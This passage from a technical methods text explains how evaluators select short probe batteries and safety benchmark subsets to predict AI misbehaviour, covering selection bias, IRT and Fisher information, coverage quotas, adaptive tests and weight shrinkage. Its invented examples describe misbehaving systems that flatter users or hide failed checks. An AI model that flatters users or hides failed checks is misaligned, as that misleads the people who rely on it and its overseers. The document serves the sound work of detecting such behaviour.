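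Avoiding duplicates increases optimism, because each new probe fits whatever the earlier ones left unexplained. In the invented noise pool, the best of the 500 probes, counting correlations in either direction, explains about 15 per cent of the variation in the labels. Each later probe explains about 15 per cent of what is left, so only 0.85¹⁰, or 20 per cent, remains unexplained after ten probes. The battery then has a correlation of 0.90 with the labels and an apparent AUC above 0.99, even though it has no predictive value.

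Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, measured a similar gap on real scores. He chose whole benchmarks instead of single items, adding them one at a time to predict a model's scores on the rest. On the knowledge test MMLU, which has 57 subjects, he had data from thousands of models. Five chosen subjects were expected to explain 92.1 per cent of the variation in the other scores, and they explained 92.0 per cent on held-out models. On BenchPress, which covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks but is missing two-thirds of the scores, the expected figure was 75.6 per cent and the actual figure was slightly below zero, so the predictions were worse than giving every model the average score. No selection method Smola tried on BenchPress was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random.

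The *lasso*, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, chooses probes and weights them in one step. It finds the weights $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the label of system $i$ and $x_{ij}$ its response to probe $j$. The last term charges for every unit of weight, and as the evaluator raises $\lambda$, more of the weights become exactly zero. She can raise it until ten probes remain. Among several near-identical probes the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, but which one it keeps can change if she adds or removes a few systems.

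Because the penalty also pulls the surviving weights towards zero, the lasso's predictions overfit less than those of forward selection. The AUC benefits less from this, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the order of the scores unchanged. On the invented noise pool, the apparent AUC of a ten-probe lasso would probably lie between the figures for ranking and forward selection. If the evaluator sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation instead of asking for ten probes, a pool of noise will often leave her with very few probes or none, which is a useful warning.

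### Clustering into representative probes

A clustering method groups probes that the same systems tend to fail and keeps one from each group. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Anchor Points, in which the distance between two probes is one minus the correlation of their responses across systems. An algorithm then chooses the $k$ representatives that minimise the total distance from every probe to its nearest representative. Each representative counts in the final score in proportion to the size of its group.

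Weighting each probe by the number of prompts it represents makes sense when the battery is a substitute for the whole pool. If the pool contains 50 wordings of one prompt, a single wording can represent them all and count 50 times. That reason doesn't apply when the battery is meant to predict misbehaviour, because the number of wordings somebody wrote has nothing to do with how well the prompt predicts it.

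Response patterns from a few systems are also an unreliable guide to which probes belong together. With only 60 systems, many of the 124,750 pairs of probes in a pool of 500 will look related by chance. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) derived similarities between prompts from the responses of 18 models, then repeated this on overlapping subsets of 12. The similarities from different subsets correlated at 0.92 for one benchmark but only 0.30 for another.

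### Fisher information

Evaluators who have fitted an IRT model can choose probes by *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a response pins down the trait $\theta$. Under the two-parameter model, the information from probe $j$ about a system at level $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the probability of the bad response. The product $P_j(1-P_j)$ is largest when the response is a toss-up, which happens when the system's level equals the probe's difficulty. Take the two probes of difficulty 1 from the earlier example, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. For a system at $\theta=1$ they give 1.0 and 0.06 units of information. For a system at $\theta=-2$ the figures are 0.01 and 0.04, so the blunter probe is the more useful one there, because the sharp probe's answer is almost certain in advance.

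Information adds up across probes, and the standard error of the estimated trait is one over the square root of the total information. Spagliardi and colleagues used this in three ways to build a fixed set of items.

*Total Fisher information* adds up what an item tells about all the training models,

$$I_j^{\text{total}} = \sum_i I_j(\theta_i)$$

and keeps the $k$ items with the highest totals. Like ranking, it judges each item on its own.

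*Marginal Fisher information* adds one item at a time, each time choosing the item that makes the sum of the models' standard errors smallest:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S} I_j(\theta_i)}}$$

Here $S$ is the set chosen so far plus the candidate. An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Item 1 gives 1.0 unit of information about system A and 0.1 about system B. Item 2 gives 0.9 and 0.1, and item 3 gives 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.7, so the total rule selects items 1 and 2, and system B remains poorly measured. The marginal rule also starts with item 1. Adding item 2 would then make the two standard errors sum to 2.96, and adding item 3 would make them sum to 2.15, so the rule selects item 3.

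The *difficulty-stratified* version divides the items into quartiles by difficulty and uses the marginal rule to pick from each quartile in turn. This guarantees some easy and some hard items.

All three versions square the estimated discriminations, which magnifies the inflation that chance produces when there are few systems. They also assume that a system's responses to different probes are independent given $\theta$. Two wordings of the same prompt violate this assumption, but the formula still counts the second wording as new information.

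### Savings on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tried these methods on six benchmarks, four with responses from 77 to 82 models and two with responses from 29. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they set aside ten models, used the rest to calibrate and choose items, and computed the rank correlation between the ten models' results on the short test and their scores on the full benchmark. They then averaged the correlations. Their threshold for success, a rank correlation of 0.90, is fairly loose with ten models. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.94.

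The following figures are for five of the benchmarks, at the shortest length tested at which an adaptive test reached 0.90. An adaptive test chooses different items for each model, whereas the marginal and total methods use one fixed set for all models.

| Benchmark | Items used, of total | Adaptive | Marginal | Total | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
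| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Spagliardi and colleagues put the saving on AIR-Bench at 99.9 per cent for the adaptive test and 99.8 per cent for a fixed set. On the other benchmarks where the adaptive test reached the threshold, excluding HarmBench, it saved 80 to 95 per cent and a fixed set saved 80 to 92 per cent.

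AIR-Bench can be cut so far mostly because it is large and repetitive, and clever selection adds little. Thirty-eight random items, 99.3 per cent fewer than the full benchmark, already reached 0.93. On HarmBench, random items did as well as selected ones. On the Anthropic Red Team set, choosing items by total information gave a worse ranking than choosing at random, as one would expect if the items with the highest totals largely repeat one another.

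The IRT methods did worst on SafetyBench, the sixth benchmark. The adaptive test reached only 0.82 after 3,000 of the 11,435 questions, whereas random sets passed 0.90 at about 556 questions and reached 0.97 by 3,000. The difficulty-stratified version reached 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the plain marginal one, but was still below the random sets. Setting ten models aside left only 19 for calibration, so poor estimates of discrimination may be partly responsible. But WMDP had equally few models and did not show such a collapse.

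### Three tests of 25 items

Besides refusal strictness, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built 25-item tests for *truthfulness* and for *contextual harm*, the trait underlying scores on one benchmark of plainly harmful requests and another of health questions. As a stricter baseline, they drew 100 random sets for each test length, with the same number of items from each benchmark as the chosen set, and converted the results to full scores in the same way. Any difference between a chosen set and a random one therefore comes from the choice of items, not from a better mix of benchmarks.

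On the held-out models, the results were:

| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items cut the error by 24 per cent for refusal strictness, 15 per cent for truthfulness and 3 per cent for contextual harm. The reduction for contextual harm is small enough to ignore.

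The advantage also disappears as tests get longer. For the average of all eight benchmarks, a fixed chosen set was more accurate than random sets at lengths of 10 to 50 items, but less accurate beyond 50. Spagliardi and colleagues saw the same convergence on AIR-Bench and attributed it to the small number of highly discriminating items. Selection soon uses them up, and a long random set contains many of them anyway. An evaluator who can run 100 probes may therefore gain nothing from choosing them by their statistics, and drawing them at random avoids inflating the validation score. With only ten probes she has more to gain from selection, but it rests on fewer items, whose statistics owe more to luck.

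### Whether the held-out models influenced the choice

A test on held-out models is fair only if those models had no part in choosing the items, but in both studies they had a small part. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the evaluated models gave the same result, apparently before they split the models. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less, and did not limit this to the training models. With 82 models or fewer, one differing response raises the variance above 0.01, so their rule also removes only the items on which every model agreed.

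This leak almost certainly made little difference. If all the models agree on an item, the training models do too, so a filter that used only the training models would also have removed it. That filter would also have removed items on which only a held-out model differed. Those items stayed in the pool, but they don't vary across the training models, so a method calibrated on those models is unlikely to choose them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only 188 of 5,255 items, including some that had no valid responses.

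Two other possible leaks deserve more attention. Spagliardi and colleagues say in their main text that they calibrated the items only on the training models, but in an appendix they describe fitting the IRT model to the full response matrix. The appendix probably refers to a separate check of how well the model fits. If that fit was used to select items, the ten held-out models would have supplied a third of the data behind the item parameters for SafetyBench and WMDP, and the agreement on those benchmarks would be too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues derived the three traits from 134 models, including the ones they later held out. This could make all the errors look slightly smaller, but the chosen and random items had the same three traits as their target, so the comparison between them should be sound.

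A filter that uses the labels would cause a much more serious problem. If the hypothetical evaluator used all 60 labels to cut her pool from 500 probes to 50 before setting some systems aside, those systems' labels would already have helped choose the 50 probes, and most of the probes that match the labels by chance would have passed the filter.

### Coverage

The most discriminating probes may all test the same behaviour. Suppose that in the invented example 18 of the 30 misbehaving systems flatter users and the other 12 hide failed checks. Each flattery probe catches 16 of the 18 flatterers, each hiding probe catches 11 of the 12 hiders, and neither kind flags any other system. A flattery probe correlates with the labels at 0.60 and a hiding probe at 0.47. If the pool has at least ten flattery probes, choosing the ten probes with the highest correlations will select only flattery probes.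 That battery separates the flatterers from the well-behaved systems but gives the hiders the same score as the well-behaved systems, so its AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Five probes of each kind would bring the AUC close to 1, even though each hiding probe has a lower correlation than the flattery probe it replaces.

The ranking in this example would be just as wrong with a million systems, because the error does not come from chance. Shrinking the estimates or correcting the AUC for optimism would not fix the ranking either, because the AUC of 0.80 is accurate.

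Forward selection would detect the hiders, because after one or two flattery probes, a hiding probe explains more of the remaining variation than another flattery probe would. Methods based on a single trait might miss them. If the pool contains many flattery probes and few hiding probes, the trait $\theta$ will mostly be flattery, so the hiding probes will appear to discriminate poorly.

Smola found that ignoring overlap between MMLU subjects produced a worse set. He ranked the subjects by their average correlation with all the others. The first subject on the list was as good a choice as any, but subjects high on the list resemble each other. Ten of them explained 88.6 per cent of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 91.1 per cent for ten random subjects and 94.5 per cent for ten chosen by a method that rewards coverage.

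Yao and colleagues report a worse failure when selecting individual prompts. Their pool had 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of general ability. The 80 prompts that correlated best with models' overall scores estimated those scores with an average error of 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for random prompts. The error for the 80 hardest prompts was 69 per cent. The chosen prompts came mostly from a single benchmark. Part of the error arises because Yao and colleagues estimated the overall score as a plain average, without adjusting for difficulty, so unusually hard prompts give estimates that are too low even if they rank the models perfectly. This part of the error would not matter for a battery that only has to separate misbehaving systems from others, but the concentration in one benchmark would.

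Software testing has the same problem. In *VisCurate*, Ishraq, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of image-processing functions that do the same thing, so that a library could keep just one of each pair. They ran both functions on 177 test inputs, including greyscale and colour images, different bit depths and degenerate cases, and compared the outputs across a range of settings. A Gaussian blur and a box blur give matching results at small blur sizes but different ones at large sizes. Tests that used only small sizes would miss the difference, however many photographs they included. Ishraq and colleagues therefore judged each pair by the setting at which the two functions differed most.

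An evaluator can protect coverage by dividing the pool by behaviour and setting a quota of probes for each part before she sees any results. The quotas have to match the battery's purpose. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread one test across all eight benchmarks instead of keeping a separate test for truthfulness, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Quotas protect only the behaviours that somebody has listed. When Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen set predicted that group no better than a random set.

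### Choosing without looking at responses

Some methods avoid optimism by never using a system's responses. Yao and colleagues turned each prompt, together with its reference answer or scoring information, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. They then chose the set $A$ that maximises

$$f(A) = \sum_{i} \max_{j\in A} w_{ij}$$

where $i$ runs over all the prompts in the pool and $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between the texts of prompts $i$ and $j$. Every prompt in the pool contributes its similarity to the nearest chosen prompt, so a second prompt on a topic already covered adds little. The objective is known as *facility location*, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. With 80 prompts, the resulting estimates of overall scores were off by 5.0 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for random prompts. Yao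 and colleagues did tune one setting, which controls how far a prompt's influence reaches, on the scores of 12 models, so the procedure was not completely blind.

Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They grouped questions with similar demands, kept one from each group, and used these to estimate the scores of the 95 newest models on a leaderboard of 28,659 questions. With about 71 questions, the average error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for random questions and 3.5 for the best method that used the responses of 300 earlier models. With about 287 questions, the error was 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for random questions, and with twice as many there was no difference between their method and random questions.

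Their method also works on a new benchmark that has been run on hardly any models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, a 1 per cent sample gave an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random questions, though this result comes from only six models. Both studies measured how well a subset reproduces a full ability score, and neither tested whether a blind choice of probes would predict misbehaviour. For behavioural probes, the 16 demands would probably have to be replaced by features such as what the system stands to gain or whether anyone seems to be watching.

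Choosing probes without looking at the labels gives an unbiased score, but the battery may be poor. In the earlier example of a partly real pool, the ten highest-ranked probes had a true AUC of about 0.75. As many probes in that pool point the wrong way as the right way, so ten chosen blind would have a true AUC of about 0.5. An evaluator who ignores the labels to avoid an inflated score also loses the information they contain about which probes work.

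She could compromise by reducing the pool from 500 to 50 without looking at responses, then ranking the 50 by the labels. If all the probes were noise, this would lower the apparent AUC from 0.93 to 0.80. In the pool where some probes carry real signal, the apparent AUC would fall from 0.97 to 0.85. But if the blind step is no better than random at keeping useful probes, the true AUC would also fall, from 0.75 to about 0.65, so the gap would narrow only from 0.22 to about 0.20. Reducing the pool first is worthwhile when it removes duplicates and probes unrelated to the criterion, but lowering optimism is not a good enough reason by itself.

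Blind methods also stop being blind if the evaluator tries several of them, or several embeddings, and keeps the battery with the highest AUC on her 60 systems. She has then used the systems' labels to choose a battery, though from a handful of candidates instead of an astronomical number.

### Fixed batteries and adaptive tests

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) distinguishes choosing all the items at once from choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. The first method produces a *fixed battery*, which gives every system the same probes. The second is an *adaptive test*. It starts from a guess at the system's trait level, usually the average, and gives the probe with the most Fisher information at that level. It then updates the estimate after each response and picks the most informative remaining probe,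 until the budget runs out. Under the information formula, probes that are too easy or too hard for a system provide little information about it. A fixed battery has to include some of these for any particular system, whereas an adaptive test soon stops giving them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on three refusal benchmarks with 18 to 34 per cent less error using ten adaptive items than using ten random ones. The advantage fell to between 4 and 21 per cent at 25 items, and by 50 items random sets were as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept more of its advantage in estimating the average of all eight, where random sets needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

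Krumdick and colleagues used a statistical model with several traits instead of one. An item's information is then a matrix with entries for each trait and each pair of traits, and the most informative item is the one that most reduces the uncertainty of the predictions the evaluator cares about. They calibrated the items on 55 AI models and tested on 10 others, over 20 random splits. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the average error in predicting a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken was below 7 percentage points. They reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 by dividing each item's information by its expected length in tokens. Adjusting for length would matter even more for behavioural probes, because a staged agent scenario can take far longer to run than a single question. Their main results exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought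 before they answer.

Adaptive testing has drawbacks for an evaluator who wants to predict misbehaviour. Two systems may answer different probes, so comparing them depends on the IRT model and on item parameters that may be badly estimated, whereas anyone can check the count of bad responses on a fixed battery. An adaptive test also concentrates on measuring the trait $\theta$ and stops testing anything that $\theta$ does not explain, so it may miss the probe that would expose a system that is safe on the common behaviours but dangerous on a rare one. Adaptive testing does not keep probes secret either, because every system starts with the same estimate and therefore gets the same first probe. A fixed battery of ten probes, with quotas for each behaviour, is usually easier to defend when a decision depends on the result.

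## Shrinking item statistics and weights

An evaluator can shrink her estimates at two points. Before choosing probes, she can pull each one's measured statistic, such as its correlation with the labels, towards a typical value. This can change which probes she picks, and it gives her a more realistic estimate of each one's strength. After choosing, she can shrink the weights that combine the probes into a score. This makes the battery's predictions less extreme, and some methods also improve how it ranks systems, but it cannot replace a bad probe.

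### An empirical-Bayes estimate for each probe

Suppose the true correlations in a pool vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the measured correlation $r_j$ of probe $j$ differs from the true one by a chance error with variance $s_j^2$. The evaluator estimates the true correlation as $\mu + B_j(r_j-\mu)$, where $B_j$ is the fraction of the probe's departure from the mean that she believes. Her average squared error is

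$$(1-B_j)^2\,\tau^2 + B_j^2\,s_j^2$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between probes, and the second is the cost of believing chance ones. The sum is smallest when

$$B_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}$$

Statisticians call this method *empirical Bayes* because the evaluator estimates $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ from the pool itself. The measured correlations vary because of both real differences and chance, so she subtracts the chance variance from the total. In the invented pool where some probes carry signal, the 500 measured correlations have a variance of 0.027. With 60 systems, chance contributes a variance of 1/59, or about 0.017. That leaves 0.010 for $\tau^2$ and gives $B_j$ = 0.37, the fraction used earlier. In a pool of pure noise, the subtraction would leave $\tau^2$ near zero and all the estimates would shrink to roughly the pool's average, so she should not build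 a battery.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when the evaluator has measured some probes more precisely than others. Suppose that in the invented example she ran a chat probe on all 60 systems and found a correlation of 0.35. She had the resources to run a long agent scenario on only 20 systems, and found a correlation of 0.45. The chance variance is 0.017 for the chat probe and 1/19, or 0.053, for the scenario, so she keeps 37 per cent of the first correlation and 16 per cent of the second. The shrunken estimates are 0.13 and 0.07, so the chat probe now ranks higher. The scenario would have needed a measured correlation of 0.81 to match it.

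If she ran every probe on the same 60 systems, $B_j$ is the same for every probe, so shrinkage corrects the size of the estimates but leaves the same ten probes ranked highest. The order can still change if she shrinks each probe towards the average of its own kind. Suppose the coding probes in the invented pool average 0.15, the flattery probes average zero, and $B_j$ is 0.37 for both. A coding probe measured at 0.30 shrinks to 0.21 and a flattery probe measured at 0.40 shrinks to 0.15, so the coding probe now ranks higher.

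The weak point is the chance variance, which the evaluator calculates from the number of systems. If systems in the same family resemble each other and she ignores this, she will underestimate the chance variance and shrink the correlations too little. For example, if the resemblance makes the real chance variance a third larger, 0.023 instead of 0.017, then $\tau^2$ is only about 0.004 and she should keep 16 per cent of each correlation, not 37.

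### Discrimination in the other half of the models

IRT discriminations need shrinkage even more than correlations do, because an estimated discrimination has no upper limit, while a correlation can't exceed 1. To measure how much of a high estimate is luck, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept only 28 per cent of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and 38 per cent on HarmBench.

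The group then repeated the test with *priors*, which are distributions chosen before the fit to describe which values are plausible. They put a log-normal prior on each item's discrimination and a normal prior on its intercept, which is $-a_jb_j$ in the notation used here. A prior works like a penalty on implausible values. When an item happens to split the models perfectly, increasing the steepness improves the fit by less and less while the penalty keeps growing, so the estimate settles at a finite value. With the priors, retention rose to 68 per cent on AdvBench and 76 per cent on HarmBench.

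High retention alone doesn't show that a prior is useful, because a prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would raise retention to 100 per cent and leave no basis for choosing between items. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the priors left most estimates unchanged and acted mainly on the runaway ones. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the priors in all their later analyses, so their results do not show how much the priors improved the short tests themselves.

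Even with priors, the top items lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination in halves of up to 96 models. The loss would probably be larger with sixty systems. Random splits also put models from the same family in both halves, so an item that works only within certain families can pass this test.

### Averaging over what the estimates leave uncertain

An evaluator can average over the plausible values of an item's parameters instead of shrinking them. Mandujano Reyes (2026) tried this in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, using 12 language models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks of general ability. The method starts with PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling. It then uses a *Laplace approximation*, which describes the uncertainty about an estimate as a normal curve centred on the fitted value. The curve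 is wide where other values would fit almost as well.

The usual method computes an item's Fisher information from its fitted difficulty alone. If that difficulty is far from the ability of interest, the information is close to zero. At the middle of the models' range of abilities, 44 per cent of the items had near-zero information, and at the top 88 per cent did. Mandujano Reyes instead drew many plausible difficulties for each item and averaged the information over them. Some draws landed near the ability of interest, so almost no items had near-zero information at the middle of the range, and only 6.5 per cent did at the top.

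Mandujano Reyes then selected the most informative items by each method, ranked the 12 models by their accuracy on those items, and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each ranking with one based on the full set. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Items | Fitted difficulty | Averaged difficulty | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
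| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78–0.79 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.86–0.88 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89–0.90 |

Averaging did better at every length from 100 items up and worse at 50, whether Mandujano Reyes used the models' accuracy on the chosen items or re-estimated their abilities from those items. Averaging therefore did better in eight of ten comparisons, but these share the same 12 models and the same fitted network, so they are far from independent. The reversal at 50 items is only 0.06, or about two of the 66 pairs of models, and Mandujano Reyes attributes it to luck. But 50 is the length closest to a battery of ten, so the result doesn't support averaging in so short a battery.

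The reference ranking is not independent of the method either, because it uses abilities that the same network estimated from all the items, including the chosen ones. Mandujano Reyes had wanted to compare with human preferences on a public leaderboard, but several of the models were no longer on it. The reference ranking is also mostly uncertain, because only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95 per cent probability. A method could therefore match it closely by reproducing its chance errors. Mandujano Reyes acknowledges that neither method reliably beat randomly chosen items at any test length.

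The averaging also left out discrimination, the parameter that chance inflates most. Mandujano Reyes kept discrimination at its fitted value because letting it vary together with difficulty made the predicted probabilities badly calibrated. Averaging over discrimination might not have helped selection, because information depends on $a_j^2$, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Suppose two invented items both have an average discrimination of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for one and 1 for the other. At its own difficulty, the more uncertain item has an average information of 0.50, almost twice the other's 0.26. A selection rule based on this average would therefore favour items with uncertain discriminations, so the evaluator needs a prior that pulls those discriminations down before averaging.

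### Ridge, lasso and equal weights

Once the evaluator has ten probes, she can fit a weight $\beta_j$ for each by logistic regression, which models the log odds that a system misbehaves as a weighted sum of its responses. The standard fit chooses the weights that maximise $\ell(\beta)$, the log-likelihood of the labels. *Ridge regression* subtracts a penalty first:

$$\ell(\beta)-\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

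The lasso penalizes $|\beta_j|$ instead of $\beta_j^2$. In linear regression with uncorrelated probes on a common scale, ridge multiplies every weight by the same fraction, while the lasso shrinks each one by the same amount and stops at zero. If the fitted weights are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, a ridge penalty might halve them to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.025, and a lasso penalty might reduce them to 0.30, 0.10 and 0. When probes are correlated, as two wordings of one prompt would be, ridge also gives them similar weights, which averages out some of the noise in their responses.

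Evaluators usually set the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They leave out a tenth of the systems at a time, fit the weights on the rest, and keep the $\lambda$ whose weights best predict the labels of the systems left out. If they have already used all the labels to choose the probes, the left-out systems have influenced that choice, and cross-validation will favour too small a penalty.

The simplest way to shrink weights is to make them all equal, as the evaluator did with the noise probes. This removes the optimism from fitting weights, but not from choosing the probes.

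Equal weights work well when the probes are similar in strength. Suppose ten invented probes each have a true correlation of 0.15 with the labels and are otherwise unrelated. Equal weights are then the best possible and give an AUC of about 0.75 on new systems. Weights fitted to 60 systems without any penalty give only about 0.68, because their chance errors add nearly as much variation to the score as the true weights do. Fitted weights do better when the probes differ greatly in strength. If one probe had a true correlation of 0.40 and the other nine had 0.03, equal weights would give an AUC of about 0.62 and fitted weights about 0.66.

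Evidence from AI benchmarks on this choice is indirect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two-parameter model with the Rasch model, which in effect weights all items equally. Separate discriminations did better on all eight benchmarks by a likelihood-ratio test and the Akaike criterion (AIC), but equal ones did better on seven by the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The penalty for each extra parameter is 2 points under AIC and about 5 under BIC with 170 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its large penalty and kept the separate discriminations, partly because the fitted values differ so much. If the question is this close with 170 models, an evaluator with 60 has good reason to start from equal weights.

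A compromise is to weight each predictor by its own relation to the outcome, without fitting the weights jointly. *Survival Prediction Based on Compound Covariate under Cox Proportional Hazard Models* (2012) compared scores built this way with ridge and lasso for predicting how long patients survive. No method was best in every setting, but the simpler scores performed more consistently than ridge and lasso, which sometimes did badly.

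### The uniform shrinkage factor and the cost of searching

An evaluator who has fitted weights without a penalty can multiply them all by one number afterwards. The Dutch statisticians Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie proposed a simple estimate of that number in 1990:

$$S = \frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the probes to a model with none, and $df$, the degrees of freedom, is the number of weights. A useless probe still raises $\chi^2$ by about 1 on average, because its weight fits chance patterns in the labels. Subtracting $df$ therefore estimates the part of $\chi^2$ that is not due to chance.

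Suppose the ten chosen probes in the invented example have a $\chi^2$ of 36. If the evaluator counts only those ten, $S$ = (36 − 10)/36 = 0.72. But if she picked them from 30 candidates, she should count all 30, which gives $S$ = (36 − 30)/36 = 0.17. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) counts all the candidates in its definition of the factor. If the unshrunken weights give a system a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving, the first factor lowers that to 83 per cent and the second to 59 per cent.

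The battery has ten weights in both cases, but the search had more opportunities to fit noise. If all 30 candidate probes were independent noise, they would contribute about 30 to $\chi^2$ in total, and the best ten would account for about 24.5 of that. Searching 30 probes for ten therefore uses roughly 24.5 degrees of freedom, more than the ten in the final battery but fewer than the 30 in the rule. Counting 24.5 would give a factor of 0.32.

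With 500 candidates, the formula gives an unusable factor of (36 − 500)/36, or −12.9, which would reverse and exaggerate every prediction. The factor would be negative whatever the data, because with 60 systems, half of them misbehaving, $\chi^2$ cannot exceed 83 even if the battery fits perfectly. Replacing 500 with a more exact allowance for the search would not help. In a large sample, the best ten of 500 noise probes, counting correlations in either direction, would contribute about 72 to $\chi^2$ by chance. That is close to the maximum of 83, so even a perfect fit would hardly be evidence of anything. *shrink.heur*, the documentation for a program that computes the factor, advises users who get a very small or negative value to build the model another way.

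Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change an inflated AUC, because it doesn't reorder the systems. It can correct the *calibration slope*, which is the slope in a logistic regression of new systems' outcomes on the log odds the model predicted for them. The slope should be 1, and a slope of 0.5 means the predicted log odds were twice as extreme as they should have been. The ideal shrinkage factor is the calibration slope that the unshrunken weights would have on new systems.

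### Whether small samples can set their own penalty

The evaluator needs shrinkage most when she has few systems, but she has to estimate the penalty or the shrinkage factor from those same few systems. Van Calster and colleagues tested how well this works by simulating medical data in 60 settings, 1,000 times each. On average, shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1. But for most methods, the amount of shrinkage applied to each sample was negatively correlated with the amount that sample needed.

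The formula for the uniform factor helps to explain this. Suppose two samples come from the same population, and ten fixed probes have a $\chi^2$ of 50 in the first and 20 in the second. The factors are 0.80 and 0.50. The first sample's $\chi^2$ is probably higher because chance exaggerated its weights more, so it needs more shrinkage, but it gets less.

One of the simulated settings is close in size to the invented example, with 50 people, half of whom have the outcome, and five uncorrelated predictors fixed in advance. The typical error in the slope there was:

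| Method | Slope typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 2.0 |
| Uniform factor from the formula | 2.9 |
| Uniform factor from the bootstrap | 1.6 |
| Ridge | 4.0 |
| Lasso | 18 |
| Firth's correction | 1.8 |

The lasso's figure is so high partly because it sometimes dropped every predictor, and Van Calster and colleagues assigned those models a slope of 10. With 100 people, all the methods were typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Ridge and lasso compared more favourably with no shrinkage when the predictors were correlated. *Firth's correction* adds a fixed term to the log-likelihood, so it has no penalty strength to estimate. It was the only method that consistently shrank more when more shrinkage was needed, though it shrank only a little. It also keeps the weights finite when the probes separate the labels perfectly, which could easily happen with ten probes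 chosen from 500.

Van Calster and colleagues looked at a real model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Its developers had used data from 754 patients, considered 52 parameters and kept 12 predictors. The formula gave a shrinkage factor of 0.89. On 312 other patients, the unshrunken model had a slope of 1.09, so its predictions were slightly too cautious, and shrinking the weights would have raised the slope to 1.22. Only 75 of those patients had cancer, so the slope could easily be above 1 by chance.

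Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, fitted a seven-predictor model of blood pressure to 262 patients and used 1,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uniform shrinkage factor and its uncertainty. The estimate was 0.94, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With only 50 of the patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, which is too wide to tell whether the weights should be more than halved or slightly increased.

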